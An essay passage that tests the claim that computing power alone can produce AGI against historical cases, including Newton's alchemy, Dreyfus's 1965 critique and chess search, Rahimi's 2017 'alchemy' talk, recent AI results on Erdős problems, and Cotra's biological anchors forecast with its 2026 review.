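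Newton's alchemy also shows how an effort can fail when the resource it needs is plentiful. A one-kilowatt fire gives off enough energy every second to turn about 250 trillion lead nuclei into gold by removing three protons from each. But the fire spreads its energy over so many atoms that no nucleus gets enough. An accelerator can concentrate energy on a few particles, and Newton had no way to do that. This is a good analogy for doubts about the strict claim, because a critic can agree that today's computers are powerful enough for AGI and still think that developers are using them in the wrong way.

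Several well-known researchers hold roughly this view, without reference to Newton. An article in the magazine Transformer quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, saying that scaling language models won't be enough for human-level AI, a position he has argued for years. The same article quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said it was now time for research again, "just with big computers".

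Even some of the people who spend the most on compute may not hold the strict claim. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that scaling won't lead to AGI, quotes OpenAI's chief executive as betting that there is another architecture to find. Altman expects it to improve on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as much as the transformer improved on its predecessor. Marcus takes this as a concession, but in the quoted words Altman says only that such an architecture probably exists and is worth looking for. He doesn't say that AGI is out of reach without it, and someone who expected scaling to succeed could still want a cheaper way to get there.

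AI researchers can measure what each increase in compute achieves, so they have a better chance than the alchemists of noticing a dead end. But like the alchemists, they have no accepted theory for working out how far away their goal is, so defenders who say it is close and critics who say it is very far are both guessing.

### One failed programme

Cegłowski defends judging a strange claim from the outside, by what it resembles. If people in robes tell you a UFO is coming, he says, you can reasonably ignore their brilliant arguments because they look like a cult. This is often sensible, but it works only if you compare the claim with a fair selection of similar cases, and critics who choose alchemy are choosing a programme they already know failed.

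Laplace's rule of succession gives some idea of how little a single case can prove. Suppose we know nothing about how often ambitious programmes succeed without a correct underlying theory, so we treat every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The chance that the next one succeeds is then (s + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of past cases and s is the number that succeeded. With no cases, the chance is 1/2. Counting Newton's alchemy as one failure lowers it to 1/3, and adding one success raises it back to 1/2. This calculation treats the cases as equally relevant, which favours the comparison with alchemy.

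Successful research programmes are also easy to find. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a simple learning machine loosely based on the brain. By 1971, according to Transformer, most AI researchers had turned from this approach to writing rules by hand, and the perceptron could have been cited as a failed programme. Today's language models are enormous networks of similar units, so the basic idea worked after all. But it needed better training methods and much more data, as well as far more compute than Rosenblatt had. Its history therefore fits the broad claim, which allows for those other improvements, better than the strict claim that compute alone is enough.

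The early history of flight is probably a better comparison for compute than alchemy. Birds had shown that flight was possible, and builders could increase engine power. In 1903 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. According to Mukunda, his aircraft fell into the Potomac River because the models he had built didn't scale. The Wrights knew from bicycles that an unstable machine can stay up if its rider constantly corrects it, and they tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Langley's extra power was not enough, but his crash didn't show that human flight was impossible, and the Wrights flew within days.

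### Marks's prediction and the Erdős problems

Marks's claim that code can't be creative is the one we can best check against recent results. Mathematics is a good place to look, because most people would call a new proof of an old conjecture creative, and a computer can check whether the proof is correct.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps an online catalogue of them, with 652 still open in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a test made from 68 conjectures that Bloom considered the most interesting and difficult. He included a problem only if a human's solution would merit publication in a high-level journal. To solve one, an AI system must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step. The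 systems work without human help or an internet connection, but they can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results, from September. Five models each attempted all 68 problems once, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. It found a counterexample to one conjecture in 15 hours for $218 and proved another in 16 hours for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

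Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with bigger budgets and changes to the set-up. Astra solved five of the problems at least once. It succeeded every time on the two it had already solved, but on two of the others it succeeded in only one attempt out of three, and 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed. The total cost rose from roughly $20,000 to more than $220,000, so Astra solved two and a half times as many problems for about eleven times the money. This is only a rough guide to how much more inference compute helps, because Epoch AI changed several things at once.

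By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Such announcements are harder to interpret than Epoch AI's run because companies rarely disclose how many problems they tried or what they spent. Some have also been wrong. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. It had instead found existing solutions in the literature.

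That can't have happened with Astra's five solutions, because nobody knew of any solution to these problems in August 2026. But a new proof doesn't necessarily contain a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famously difficult problem may need only a small, overlooked change to an existing method, and that experts may need time to tell whether this is the case. Bloom expected solutions to the problems on his list to contain important new ideas "with high probability". He had criticised earlier uses of Erdős problems to measure AI, yet he calls AI's solutions to three other Erdős problems, including the unit distance conjecture, a watershed for its ability to do meaningful research.

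Marks could reply that OpenAI trained Astra to solve problems and that it did so, just as AlphaGo played Go. That reply would save his claim only by making it impossible to refute, because developers train every model to do something. His Bach example gives a more useful standard, by which a program is creative if it goes beyond the style of what it learned from. A proof that no mathematician had found meets at least part of that standard. Whether the proof is closer to another Bach fugue or to Stravinsky depends on how new its ideas are.

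Marks also says that any creativity in a program belongs to the programmer. That is hard to believe in Astra's case, because nobody at OpenAI could have given it a proof that nobody had. People did play a part earlier, when Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a different open problem. But Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three models later solved the same problem in Epoch AI's own set-up, at least some of the time, so the two men's skill was not essential.

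The singularity that Marks was arguing against requires an AI that can design a better AI. He wrote that a program can write a better program only if the programmer tells it what to do. Mukunda reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that the company's engineers merge. This figure is the company's own and doesn't show who had the ideas, so Marks could still be right that the programmer has to supply them.

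Astra's 66 failures in the first run don't support his argument much either. Nearly every mathematician would have failed all 68, and a test that most experts fail can't show that a machine lacks an ability they have. Astra's two successes also don't show that compute produced the ability, because comparing commercial models doesn't isolate the effect of compute.

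## Two earlier charges of alchemy: Dreyfus in 1965 and Rahimi in 2017

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called AI research alchemy in 1965, when most programs followed rules that people had written by hand. He thought researchers would miss their goal because their underlying theory of intelligence was wrong. Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, called machine learning alchemy in 2017, when the best systems learned from data. He thought the field's results were real but that nobody could explain them, and he made no claim about AGI.

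### Early success, then stagnation

Dreyfus was an outsider to AI. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus's brother Stuart worked for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, which hired Dreyfus to evaluate the AI work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Simon had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared such predictions with the results achieved by then.

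He found that quick successes had usually led to large claims and then to unexpected difficulties. A chess program at Los Alamos beat a weak player on a reduced board in 1956, but four years later a program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Their Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a landmark work of logic, yet in 1962 Newell wrote that most of the problems in organising such programs still had no satisfactory solution. Five government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation in the decade after the first mechanical dictionary, and learned mainly that language is much more complicated than anyone had expected.

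Dreyfus thought researchers were mistaking success on easy tasks for the first stage of success on hard ones, like a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon. Alchemists had made the same mistake. They had distilled mercury from what looked like dirt, so they spent centuries trying to get gold from lead by similar means. Dreyfus also mocked two AI researchers for writing that nobody had proved human-level machine intelligence impossible, pointing out that a fifteenth-century alchemist could have said the same about the philosophers' stone.

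### What people do that programs did not

According to Dreyfus, the wrong theory was that all thinking consists of small, explicit steps like those of a computer program. He described three human abilities that he believed did not work this way.

He called one of them fringe consciousness, the ability to use information without attending to it. In a transcript that Simon had published, a chess player notices that his opponent's rook is undefended, then works through possible moves. Dreyfus called the first step "zeroing in" and the second "counting out". He doubted that the player had found the rook by unconsciously checking every piece, because a mind that could do that quickly and accurately would have no reason to switch to slow conscious checking.

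Another was the ability to tell what is essential in a problem from what is accidental. A program by Newell, Shaw and Simon could plan a proof by ignoring minor details. But before it ran, they had sorted its twelve rules of logic into eight that made important changes and four that did not. Dreyfus argued that this sorting was the part that needed insight, and that people had done it.

The last was tolerance of ambiguity. Dreyfus borrowed an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an expert on machine translation. In a story about a boy looking for his toy box, we read that "the box was in the pen". People know that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could work this out, since it would need the endless general knowledge that people have. Dreyfus added that people make a meaning only as precise as they need it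 to be. "Stand near me" can mean a few inches away or a mile away, depending on whether you are talking to a child in a crowd or a scientist at a bomb test.

Dreyfus's best evidence came from Newell and Simon. They had compared the steps of their General Problem Solver, a program meant to imitate human reasoning, with what a person said aloud while solving the same problem. The program explained everything except five points. Dreyfus replied that Galileo could hardly have announced a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects. This was a fair criticism of the program as a theory of human thought, but it did not show that a machine must think as people do to get the same results.

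### Why faster machines would not be enough

Chess programs of the time looked ahead by trying moves, then replies to them, and so on. If each player has about 30 legal moves, looking six half-moves ahead (three by each side) means examining 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences. Looking eight ahead means examining 900 times as many, so a machine a thousand times faster can search only about one full move further in the same time. Programmers therefore used heuristics, rules of thumb that discard unpromising moves early. Dreyfus objected that every heuristic so far either discarded some good moves or left the number of sequences growing exponentially.

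Dreyfus was more cautious about hardware than his reputation suggests. He wrote that only experiment could show how much progress faster machines and cleverer heuristics could bring, though he suspected the limit was near.

Dreyfus's objection about everyday life was that a programmer could never finish listing the facts that might matter, and a faster computer would only get through an endless list more quickly. A computer betting on a horse race, for example, can consider each horse's age, jockey and past results, but the race may depend on whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod or whether the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner.

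Dreyfus did accept that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain from the laws of physics, given enough memory and time, which is close to the limit claim about compute. But nobody knew the equations, and he thought solving them for even the simplest reaction would take prohibitively long. He concluded that, in practice, significant progress on chess or language would need an entirely different sort of computer. If he was right, the strict and broad claims were both false for digital machines.

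### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, answered Dreyfus with a long and often insulting memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Papert accuses Dreyfus of technical incompetence on nearly every page, but several of his arguments are good.

He pointed out that most of the programs Dreyfus discussed came from a 1963 anthology of early work. Anyone who reads only the earliest papers in a young field will see rapid success and then nothing. Some of the failures may also have been ordinary programming errors. That was plausible, since one program made the worst possible move twice in a row at the first United States computer chess championship two years later, according to Communications of the ACM.

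Papert noticed that people at the races don't know about the goldenrod either. A machine that sometimes overlooks a decisive fact is not superhuman, but it could still be as intelligent as a person. This weakens Dreyfus's argument considerably, though it does not explain how a machine could choose relevant facts as well as an ordinary person does.

On the question of compute, Papert's most important complaint was that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers. Even if programs failed on the small machines of the 1950s, a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed. Papert wrote that Dreyfus's theory had room for no number between "twenty" and "enormous". He thought that an intelligent system would have to be large, because it would need a great deal of knowledge, and that the main constraints were money and skilled people.

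Yet he did not think scale alone would produce intelligence. He classed as romantics those who hoped that intelligence would emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines. Today's language models start with random parameters and organise themselves through training, so the method that worked best was closer to the romantics' than to his.

### Dreyfus against Mac Hack

In 1967 Dreyfus played chess against Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and lost. *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*, an online record of the program's games, lists the game as 37 moves long. According to Papert, who says he arranged the match, a newsletter then reprinted the game beside Dreyfus's remark that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction.

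He was right about that sentence. But his paper also predicted that significant progress in chess, among other activities, would have to wait for a new kind of computer. Losing one game did not refute that prediction, particularly since Greenblatt, in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Richard Greenblatt* (2005), describes Dreyfus as a weaker player than he thought he was. Mac Hack's tournament results are better evidence. It drew one game and lost four in its first tournament, won one and lost four in its second, and won three and drew one in its third. The Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* gives its rating as 1400, about the level of a good high-school player.

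Greenblatt had started writing Mac Hack after reading the output of an earlier program by Alan Kotok, which horrified him. Kotok's program considered its four top-rated moves at each of the first two levels, then three, three, two, two, one and one, for at most 576 sequences. Greenblatt thought this far too narrow, because a program's initial rating of a move is unreliable and it has to compare several moves to find out which is good. At its tournament settings, Mac Hack considered 15, 15, 9, 9 and 7 moves over five levels, or up to 127,575 sequences. Greenblatt also gave it about fifty heuristics based on his own knowledge of chess, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from more searching and how much from better heuristics.

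### Brute force in chess

Later programs separated the two more clearly. In 1973 David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University stopped trying to pick out plausible moves and made their program examine every legal move to a fixed depth, and it played better. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs ran the kind of test needed to check the strict claim. He played versions of his program Belle against one another, changing only how far ahead they looked. Each extra half-move added roughly 200 rating points, enough to score about 76% against the shallower version, although the gains shrank with depth.

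Search also came to require less computation without becoming less accurate. Alpha-beta pruning, which Kotok's program already used, stops examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than an alternative. It always reaches the same decision as a full search to the same depth. With the best ordering of moves, it examines only about 54,000 positions instead of 729 million. So Dreyfus was wrong to think that pruning had to throw away good moves or leave the number of possibilities unmanageable, although the number still grows exponentially with depth.

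In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by examining about 200 million positions a second with specially built chips. A digital computer had fulfilled Simon's prediction, thirty years late. Although grandmasters had helped prepare its openings and its developers had programmed it to evaluate positions, Deep Blue depended on search far more than any human player does.

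AlphaZero, which Google's DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, because it had learned which moves deserved attention. In 2024 DeepMind researchers trained a network that played online blitz chess at grandmaster level without looking ahead at all. Stockfish had already done the searching when it evaluated the positions used to train the network.

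Dreyfus was therefore right that strong chess can involve something like zeroing in, and that this saves much counting out. He was wrong that digital computers could not zero in, and he underestimated how well they could play without doing so. Chess does not settle his argument about the racehorse, because a chess position contains everything a player needs to know.

### Hand-written rules and learned ones

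Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh assess Dreyfus as a forecaster in *AI prediction case study 2* and find him remarkably prescient for someone with no background in AI. Their judgment is fair about rule-based AI. None of Simon's predictions came true by 1967. The American government largely stopped paying for machine translation after a critical report in 1966. The most determined attempt to write down common sense was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984. His team entered millions of facts and rules by hand over several decades, but the result never came close to a person's general understanding.

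Learning systems have most clearly escaped Dreyfus's criticism in their use of language. Dreyfus wrote that a computer could translate properly only if its programmers made it learn about the world. But he thought that learning a language already required the three human abilities, so he did not think this solved the problem. In 2012 Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed a test made of sentences much like Bar-Hillel's, which a reader can interpret only by knowing something about the objects in them. By 2022 language models had done so well on the test that a review of it co-written by Gary Marcus had "defeat" in its title. Ordinary chatbots can now explain why the box must be in a playpen. The models learned what they needed to know about boxes and pens from text, without anyone having to list every fact for them.

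Much of Dreyfus's mistake was to assume that a digital computer could not work naturally with patterns and vague similarities, as the mathematician Claude Shannon, whom he quoted, hoped a future computer would. Neural networks now do this on digital chips. Each step is explicit arithmetic, but no line of the program specifies what a face looks like or what "near" means. Dreyfus was close to seeing this when he observed that a computer simulating the chemistry of a brain would not be reasoning in explicit steps about whatever the brain was thinking. He dismissed the idea because nobody knew the brain's equations. Training a neural network avoids that problem because nobody has to know its parameters in advance.

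Dreyfus's worry about separating the essential from the accidental applies to learning systems in a weaker form. A network learns whatever features predict the right answer in its training data, and these may not be the ones that matter. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Some did worse on images from hospitals that were not in their training data, and a network could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than another, so identifying the hospital helped predict the diagnosis in the training data but would not help a doctor elsewhere. Better data can reduce such errors, so they do not show a fixed limit of the kind Dreyfus had in mind.

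When neural networks revived in the 1980s, the Dreyfus brothers took them seriously as a rival to hand-written rules. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, they argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared human needs, emotions and something like a human body. Language models count against a strong version of this claim because they generalise usefully from text alone, though whether they generalise *as people do* is still disputed. Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* describes a recent revival of the 1965 paper among people who think events have proved it right. However, the paper's case against hand-written rules has held up much better than its case against digital computers.

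### Rahimi's complaint

Rahimi's target was a field that was succeeding. At the end of 2017 he and Benjamin Recht won a prize at NIPS, the leading machine learning conference, for a paper they had published there ten years earlier. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. A listener's notes in *NIPS 2017 videos (if anybody is interested)* (2017) also record him saying that he missed the "rigor police", researchers who used to demand careful justification for every method. (Alchemy's history suffered a little in the coverage. Synced (2017) credited Newton with helping to end it.)

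Rahimi thought methods that nobody understood were good enough for sharing photos, but not for systems that affect people's health or public debate. He was not calling the results false, since alchemists had made real advances in metallurgy, glass and dyes. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes him as saying that alchemists also believed they could turn base metals into gold and cure diseases with leeches.

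One of his examples was batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google had introduced in 2015. A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, and during training it usually handles a small batch of examples at a time. Batch normalisation takes the values that one unit produces across the batch, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. The values 2, 4 and 6, for example, become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. The network then multiplies the results by one learned number and adds another, so it can use a different scale if that works better.

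With this change, Ioffe and Szegedy's image classifier reached the same accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps. They explained that when the early layers change during training, the distribution of inputs to the later layers changes too, so the later layers have to keep readjusting. They called this "internal covariate shift" and said that normalisation reduced it. Rahimi complained that almost everyone used the technique, yet nobody had shown that it reduced the shift or that reducing the shift would speed up training.

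His suspicion was justified. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT added random noise after the normalisation, which made the distribution of inputs to later layers change even more than in a network without normalisation. The noisy network still trained much faster. They suggested that the technique makes the error change more smoothly as the parameters change, which allows larger and more reliable steps. The original explanation was therefore probably wrong, but batch normalisation did save compute. It is a good example of the ordinary improvements that the broad claim relies on, and researchers found it without a correct theory.

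Rahimi and his colleagues later proposed some practical remedies. MindBlog (2018) describes one of them, "ablation studies", in which researchers remove one part of a system at a time to find out what each part does. They also recommended checking whether an improvement in some cases makes others worse. In the same article, François Chollet, then at Google, complained that researchers relied on "folklore and magic spells", for example when they chose a learning rate, the number that sets how much a network changes after each mistake.

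### Technology before theory

Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. His examples include the telescope, which came before the theory of optics, and the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics. He wrote that theorists prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only when it has become important in practice.

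The steam engine is a strong example of an invention that came before its theory. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines. LeCun's claim that the computer came before computer science is weaker, because Alan Turing described a general-purpose computer mathematically in 1936, before anyone had built one. In other cases, theory clearly came first. James Clerk Maxwell predicted radio waves more than twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced them, and nobody made gold from another element until physicists had discovered the nucleus.

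LeCun's examples count against the argument from Newton's alchemy, but they do not show that practical work usually succeeds without a correct theory, because people remember successes such as the telescope and forget most of the devices that never worked.

Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares early cryptography to alchemy. People used the Vigenère cipher from the sixteenth century and thought it was unbreakable until Charles Babbage and Friedrich Kasiski independently found a way to break it in the nineteenth. Its users had no theory they could use to determine whether it was secure or whether nobody clever enough had attacked it yet. Similarly, a machine learning method can do well on every test so far and then fail in a situation nobody thought to test.

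LeCun's strongest argument was that researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks worked well, because no theory guaranteed that training would reach a good solution. Many turned to methods with better mathematical guarantees and worse results. If he is right, demanding a theory first would have delayed the systems that people now want explained. But Rahimi wasn't asking anyone to give up neural networks, and LeCun agreed that the field needed to understand them better. They disagreed mostly about how urgent this was and whether "alchemy" was a fair word.

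Neither Rahimi nor LeCun was arguing about whether compute is enough for AGI. LeCun's later criticism of scaling is consistent with what he said in 2017, because he can believe both that engineers should build first and explain later and that language models are the wrong thing to build.

### The theory of deep learning in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about how much remains unexplained. Much of the argument goes back to an experiment that Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues published in 2017. They gave the pictures in a training set random labels, so there was no pattern to learn, and found that standard networks could memorise every label. Textbooks usually say that a model flexible enough to memorise noise should do badly on new examples. Yet the same networks did well on new pictures when they were trained with correct labels.

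In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University argues that existing theory can explain this. A model can be flexible enough to fit almost anything and still tend toward simple solutions when the data allow them. He points out that much simpler models behave the same way, so the puzzle is not special to neural networks. This explains how good results are possible, but is much less useful for predicting what a particular network will learn.

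Theory has also begun to replace some of the folklore that Chollet complained about. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues used the mathematics of very wide networks to work out how to enlarge a network without changing its best learning rate. They chose the settings on a 40-million-parameter model and used them to train a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which beat the published results for the original model of that size. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and colleagues argue that results like this are the beginnings of a real science, which they call "learning mechanics". They expect it to predict overall features of training and performance, much as physics can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

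Others stress how little anyone understands the finished systems. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that nobody can say precisely why a generative model makes the choices it does, and that this is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. His claim is hard to reconcile with LeCun's history, in which it is normal for inventors not to understand their inventions. Newcomen didn't know thermodynamics, but he knew what each valve in his engine was for, whereas a language model's developers cannot say what most of its parameters do.

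These positions are compatible, because a theory of how networks train need not explain what a trained network is doing. Neither kind of understanding yet lets researchers calculate how much compute a network would need to acquire a given ability. Scaling laws predict how a model's error will fall, but they too are observed patterns that have not been fully explained, and people have had to estimate how much compute would be enough for AGI in other ways.

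## The biological anchors forecast: a compute budget for human-level AI

Most estimates of how much compute AGI needs start from the brain because it is the only working example of general intelligence. Ajeya Cotra made the most detailed estimate in 2020, when she worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a human-level system, then projected how fast developers' compute would grow to find the year when they could afford the training run.

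### Moravec and the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec had been making simpler estimates since the 1970s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls comparing the switching operations in a brain with those in computer circuits and getting about 10¹² operations a second. AI researchers' computers could then do only about a million, so the estimate seemed horribly pessimistic.

His later estimate started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understand it unusually well. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) estimated that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or 10⁹, instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions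 a second.

Moravec's estimate assumes that the rest of the brain works much like the retina, and that efficient programs can do what groups of neurons do without simulating each one. He thought his figure was probably too low for simulating real neurons. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that such a simulation would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second with a simple model of each neuron and 10²² with a detailed electrical one. Joseph Carlsmith, whose 2020 estimate Cotra used, thought 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not enough to match what the brain can do. Baruth's argument requires identifying a "chimpanzee-scale" computer, which nobody can do with estimates this far apart.

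Moravec was good at forecasting hardware. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he expected cheap machines to reach his figure in the 2020s, and a $2,000 graphics card released in 2025 does about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. But in 1988 he had also predicted human-level AI by 2010. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), the AI did not arrive on time even though the hardware came almost exactly when he expected.

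### Cotra's six anchors

Moravec estimated how fast a computer would have to be to run a mind. Cotra also estimated how much compute it would take to train one, which depends on how much data the system has to learn from. Her target was a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if people ran many copies of it. This is not the same as AGI, but she based her estimates on human intelligence, so people usually read them as estimates for human-level AI.

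Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, multiplied three quantities for most of her estimates:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × effective horizon × number of data points

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, such as three or four words of text. Cotra guessed that a transformative model would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. She set this at ten times her figure for the brain because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's.

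The effective horizon is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. Feedback comes almost at once for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for one learning to run a company. Cotra considered anything from one second to many years plausible and called the effective horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

The number of data points depends on the model's size. Cotra expected about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses, and assumed that a model with ten times as many parameters would need roughly six times as much data. With a typical horizon of 8.8 hours (32,000 seconds) per data point, her median was 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Dividing that by 10¹⁶ and then by 32,000 gives about 10¹⁴ data points.

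Cotra called her six ways of estimating the total "biological anchors" and gave each a probability:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much compute as a brain uses by age 32, with an allowance for less efficient learning | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network with a horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
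| Genome | A model as fast as the brain, with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network with a horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network with a horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes about as much compute as all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
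| None of these | Even the evolution figure is too low | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from a brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, for a total of 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand, partly because AI systems learn much less efficiently than children. GPT-3, for example, was trained on roughly a hundred lifetimes' worth of text. She then gave less weight to the lowest amounts, since a company would probably have built a transformative model already if so little computation were enough. This raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

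For the evolution anchor, she assumed that our average ancestor's nervous system was like that of a nematode, a tiny worm, and performed about 10,000 FLOP per second. With 10²¹ such animals alive at any time for 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP. Some later summaries give other figures, including 10⁴⁵. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* proposes 1.8 × 10⁴⁰ as an upper bound, which makes little difference to a set of estimates that spans thirteen orders of magnitude.

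Cotra gave 35% probability to the anchors below the medium-horizon one and 35% to everything above it, so her median had to fall near 10³⁴ or 10³⁵. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, points out that the forecast barely changes if you keep only the medium-horizon anchor, but this doesn't mean that six independent methods agree.

### From an amount to a date

To turn these amounts into dates, Cotra had to project effective compute. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, this is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If researchers halve the compute needed for a given result, they double the effective compute of every chip.

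Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* sets out her assumptions for the period after 2025. The price of compute would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. Better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years. Together, these assumptions make effective compute grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year before the limits begin to slow it.

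Her model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and she rounded her median to 2050. When she posted *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". In 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

### The 2026 review

In February 2026 Alexander compared the forecast with actual progress in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He used Epoch AI's data and an earlier review of Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which extended Cotra's work. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, but it grew about 10.7 times a year, with physical compute contributing a factor of 3.6 and algorithmic progress a factor of 3.0.

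We can see how much this matters by starting from GPT-3, at roughly 10²³ FLOP, and aiming for 10³⁵, near the middle of Cotra's range. The difference is twelve orders of magnitude, and the time to cover it is 12 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth:

- At 3.6 times a year, 12 / 0.556 = 21.6 years, which leads from 2020 to about 2042.
- At 10.7 times a year, 12 / 1.029 = 11.7 years, which leads to about 2032.

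This simple division leaves out the limits on spending and prices. The expected growth rate is also uncertain, because *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, another update of Davidson's model, puts expected growth at 2.5 times a year and actual growth at 12 times. At 2.5 times a year, growth to the required compute takes 30 years and ends close to Cotra's own median. On either pair of figures, effective compute grew much faster than she and Davidson expected.

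Most of the error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed about 30% a year, and Alexander's figure is 200%. She had relied mainly on Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's study of image classifiers, programs that identify what a picture shows. By 2019 the best of these needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, a 2012 network. The compute needed had halved every 16 months, but Cotra chose a slower rate because a transformative model seemed harder to improve than a program with one simple benchmark. Alexander thinks she should have expected the opposite, because researchers had already made most of the easy improvements on AlexNet's task. Cotra had admitted that, of the main components, she had "spent the least time" on algorithmic progress.

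Growth rates multiply, so comparing their logarithms shows how much each contributed. The logarithm is 0.556 for physical compute and 0.477 for algorithmic progress, so physical compute supplied about 54% of the growth. With 2020 methods, physical compute alone would have needed the full 21.6 years. Performing 10³⁵ FLOP on today's chips, at about 10¹² FLOP per joule, would use as much energy as the world now consumes in 160 years.

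The record therefore doesn't support the strict claim, since nearly half of the growth came from changes that claim excludes. It fits the broad claim better, but it covers only what went into AI systems. Growth in effective compute doesn't show whether 10³⁵ is the right target.

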